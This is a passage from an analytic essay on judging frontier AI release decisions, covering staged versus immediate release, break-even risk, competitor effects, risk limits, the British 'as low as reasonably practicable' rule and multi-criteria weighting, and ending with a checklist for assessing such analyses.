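Koessler and colleagues consider the difficulty of estimating AI risks the main argument against relying on numerical limits, and it applies equally to cost-benefit analysis. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers don't fully understand why AI systems fail, and companies and governments each hold part of the evidence. But a developer who releases a model has acted as if the risk were low enough, even if no one estimated it. A break-even calculation can help by finding how high the risk must be to change the decision. If the options' chances of disaster stay in the same proportions as in the example, staged release is best under a constant value when immediate release has more than a 1-in-2,000 chance of causing the disaster. With an exponent of 1.2, the cut-off is about 1 in 32,000.

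If even that is too hard to judge, the analyst can compare how much each mistake would cost. Choosing staged release over immediate release can't lose more than $4 billion, however small the chance of disaster. Choosing immediate release loses over $120 billion in the worst row of the table. Ziosi and colleagues mention a fuller version of this approach, robust decision making, which climate researchers use to test options across many possible futures. The answer depends on which futures the analyst includes, so a critic can fairly object to an extreme one.

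Many of the people at risk have no say in the decision. Suppose the disaster would kill people around the world in proportion to each country's population, and an American agency counts only the 4% of victims who are American. With an exponent of 1.2, the cost of the disaster under immediate release falls from almost $16 billion to about $0.33 billion, and immediate release again ranks first. The analyst's mistake is counting only American victims, and the remedy is to count everyone and show the national result separately. Whichever group the analyst chooses, benefits and harms have to be counted for the same people, so if the $200 billion includes gains to foreign users, the deaths must include foreign victims.

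A developer may also object that holding back achieves nothing because a competitor will release a similar model anyway. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, gives this objection some support: once one company has demonstrated a capability, others can usually reproduce it at a falling cost, so controls delay them only for a limited time. The analyst can include this in the estimate. Suppose a rival's release would cancel the whole effect of staging on the chance of disaster. With an exponent of 1.2, staged release still ranks first unless the chance of a rival's release is above about 68%. A rival's release would also reduce what society loses by waiting, because people could use the rival's model in the meantime. Sytsma recommends using the time to build defences, which fits the case for giving defenders early access.

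The competitor argument justifies almost anything if taken too far. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Several companies already measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so the baseline can rise with every release. Small risks from successive releases add up, so an analyst should report the total risk as well as the increase. The argument that a country must release quickly to win a race assumes that whoever develops the strongest system first wins. Jackson argues that countries compete for net benefits, after subtracting the costs of accidents and misuse, and that countries which manage those costs well could overtake the early leader.

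Some harms have no agreed price, including discrimination, loss of privacy and the erosion of trust in what people read. Ziosi and colleagues regard cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to frontier AI partly for this reason. It is a good reason not to base the decision on the total alone, but the analyst can still use the total to work out how large the unpriced harms would have to be to change the decision. Under a constant value, immediate release comes out $3.2 billion ahead of staged release, or about $10 per American. If people would pay more than that to avoid the extra unpriced harm from an immediate release, staged release is better. The analyst should treat unpriced benefits the same way, since a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

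### Limits, reasonable practicability and weighted scores

A regulator could set a limit on risk instead of adding up costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that sets its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They also argue that a common limit for cyberattacks and biological attacks would stop the company from spending heavily on preventing one while neglecting the other. But a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk, and someone still has to choose the limit.

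Copying a risk limit from another industry doesn't settle what the limit should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Limits on individual risk vary less, and many regulators use a 1-in-a-million chance of death per year. If all the deaths in the example fell within one year among 330 million Americans, immediate release would add 1.8 in a million to each person's risk, staged release 1.3 and the delay 0.9, so only the delay would meet that limit. Choosing the delay over staged release would give up $45 billion of benefits to avert 110 expected deaths, or about $409 million per death averted.

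A regulator could allow for large benefits by setting a looser risk limit, but choosing the right limit requires a cost-benefit analysis. Few regulators have done one systematically. Maritime regulators came close by estimating how much benefit society gets from aviation for each death it causes and applying that ratio to shipping. They measured the benefit by company revenue, which would be a poor measure for AI.

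British safety law sets two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and one below the lower limit needs no further action. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the example, moving from immediate to staged release costs $5 billion and averts 180 expected deaths worth $1.8 billion, so the cost is 2.8 times the benefit. The developer must therefore stage the release if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, but not if it means more than twice. Moving from staged release to the delay costs 41 times the benefit, which is grossly disproportionate by either threshold.

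Critics say the rule is vague and can stifle innovation. Like catastrophe aversion, it favours safety, but it gives the same extra weight to deaths that occur separately as to deaths in a disaster. A public averse only to disasters would therefore disagree with the extra weight it gives to deaths in ordinary accidents.

In a multi-criteria analysis, the analyst scores each option on several criteria and weights the scores. Suppose the best option on each criterion scores 100 and the worst scores 0.

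| Option | Benefits | Separate deaths | Chance of disaster | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Staged release | 90 | 50 | 89 | 76 |
| One-year delay | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 |

The weights in this method imply a price on life. Equal weights treat the $50 billion range in benefits across the options as equal in importance to the range of 200 separate deaths, which implies $250 million per death. The same calculation for the disaster gives about $556 million per expected death. Someone could defend those values, but people who choose equal weights because they seem neutral probably don't know they have chosen them. The method is most useful for harms that nobody can price, as long as the analyst also reports the implied prices for harms that people can price.

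Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help set their capability thresholds, and that they not let risk estimates or limits alone settle a decision until the estimates improve. It is sensible to use a limit first to reject options that are too dangerous whatever their benefits, and then to compare the remaining options by cost-benefit analysis. If the limit rejects the option with the largest net benefit, as it does in the example, the decision-maker should re-examine both the limit and the valuation.

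### A checklist for judging an analysis

1. Does the analyst compare several ways of releasing the model, including staged release, early access for defenders and never releasing it?
2. Does every probability measure the change from what would otherwise happen, allowing for competitors? Does the analyst also report the total risk from all releases so far?
3. What evidence supports the claimed effect of the safeguards, and how much smaller could it be before the ranking changed?
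4. Where the probabilities are uncertain, did the analyst use the average of the plausible values, which is usually higher than the middle one?
5. Does the ranking survive a different value per life? In the three-option example, the British value of about $2.7 million moves the switching exponent from 1.12 to 1.22.
6. Does the analyst show the constant-value result beside any non-linear one, and state the exponent or γ at which the best option changes?
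7. If the valuation came from a survey, did respondents consider a disaster of similar size and kind, and did the researchers test for scope insensitivity and a premium for zero?
8. Did the analyst count knock-on effects only once, either in the non-fatal harm or in the exponent?
9. Do the benefits and the harms cover the same people, and does the analyst show who gains and who bears the risk?
10. Does the analyst list the unpriced harms and benefits, and say how large they would have to be to change the ranking?
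11. Who estimated the risk, and would a low figure benefit them? Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different assessor, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the total.
12. For a staged release, did the developer say in advance what finding would stop the next stage?
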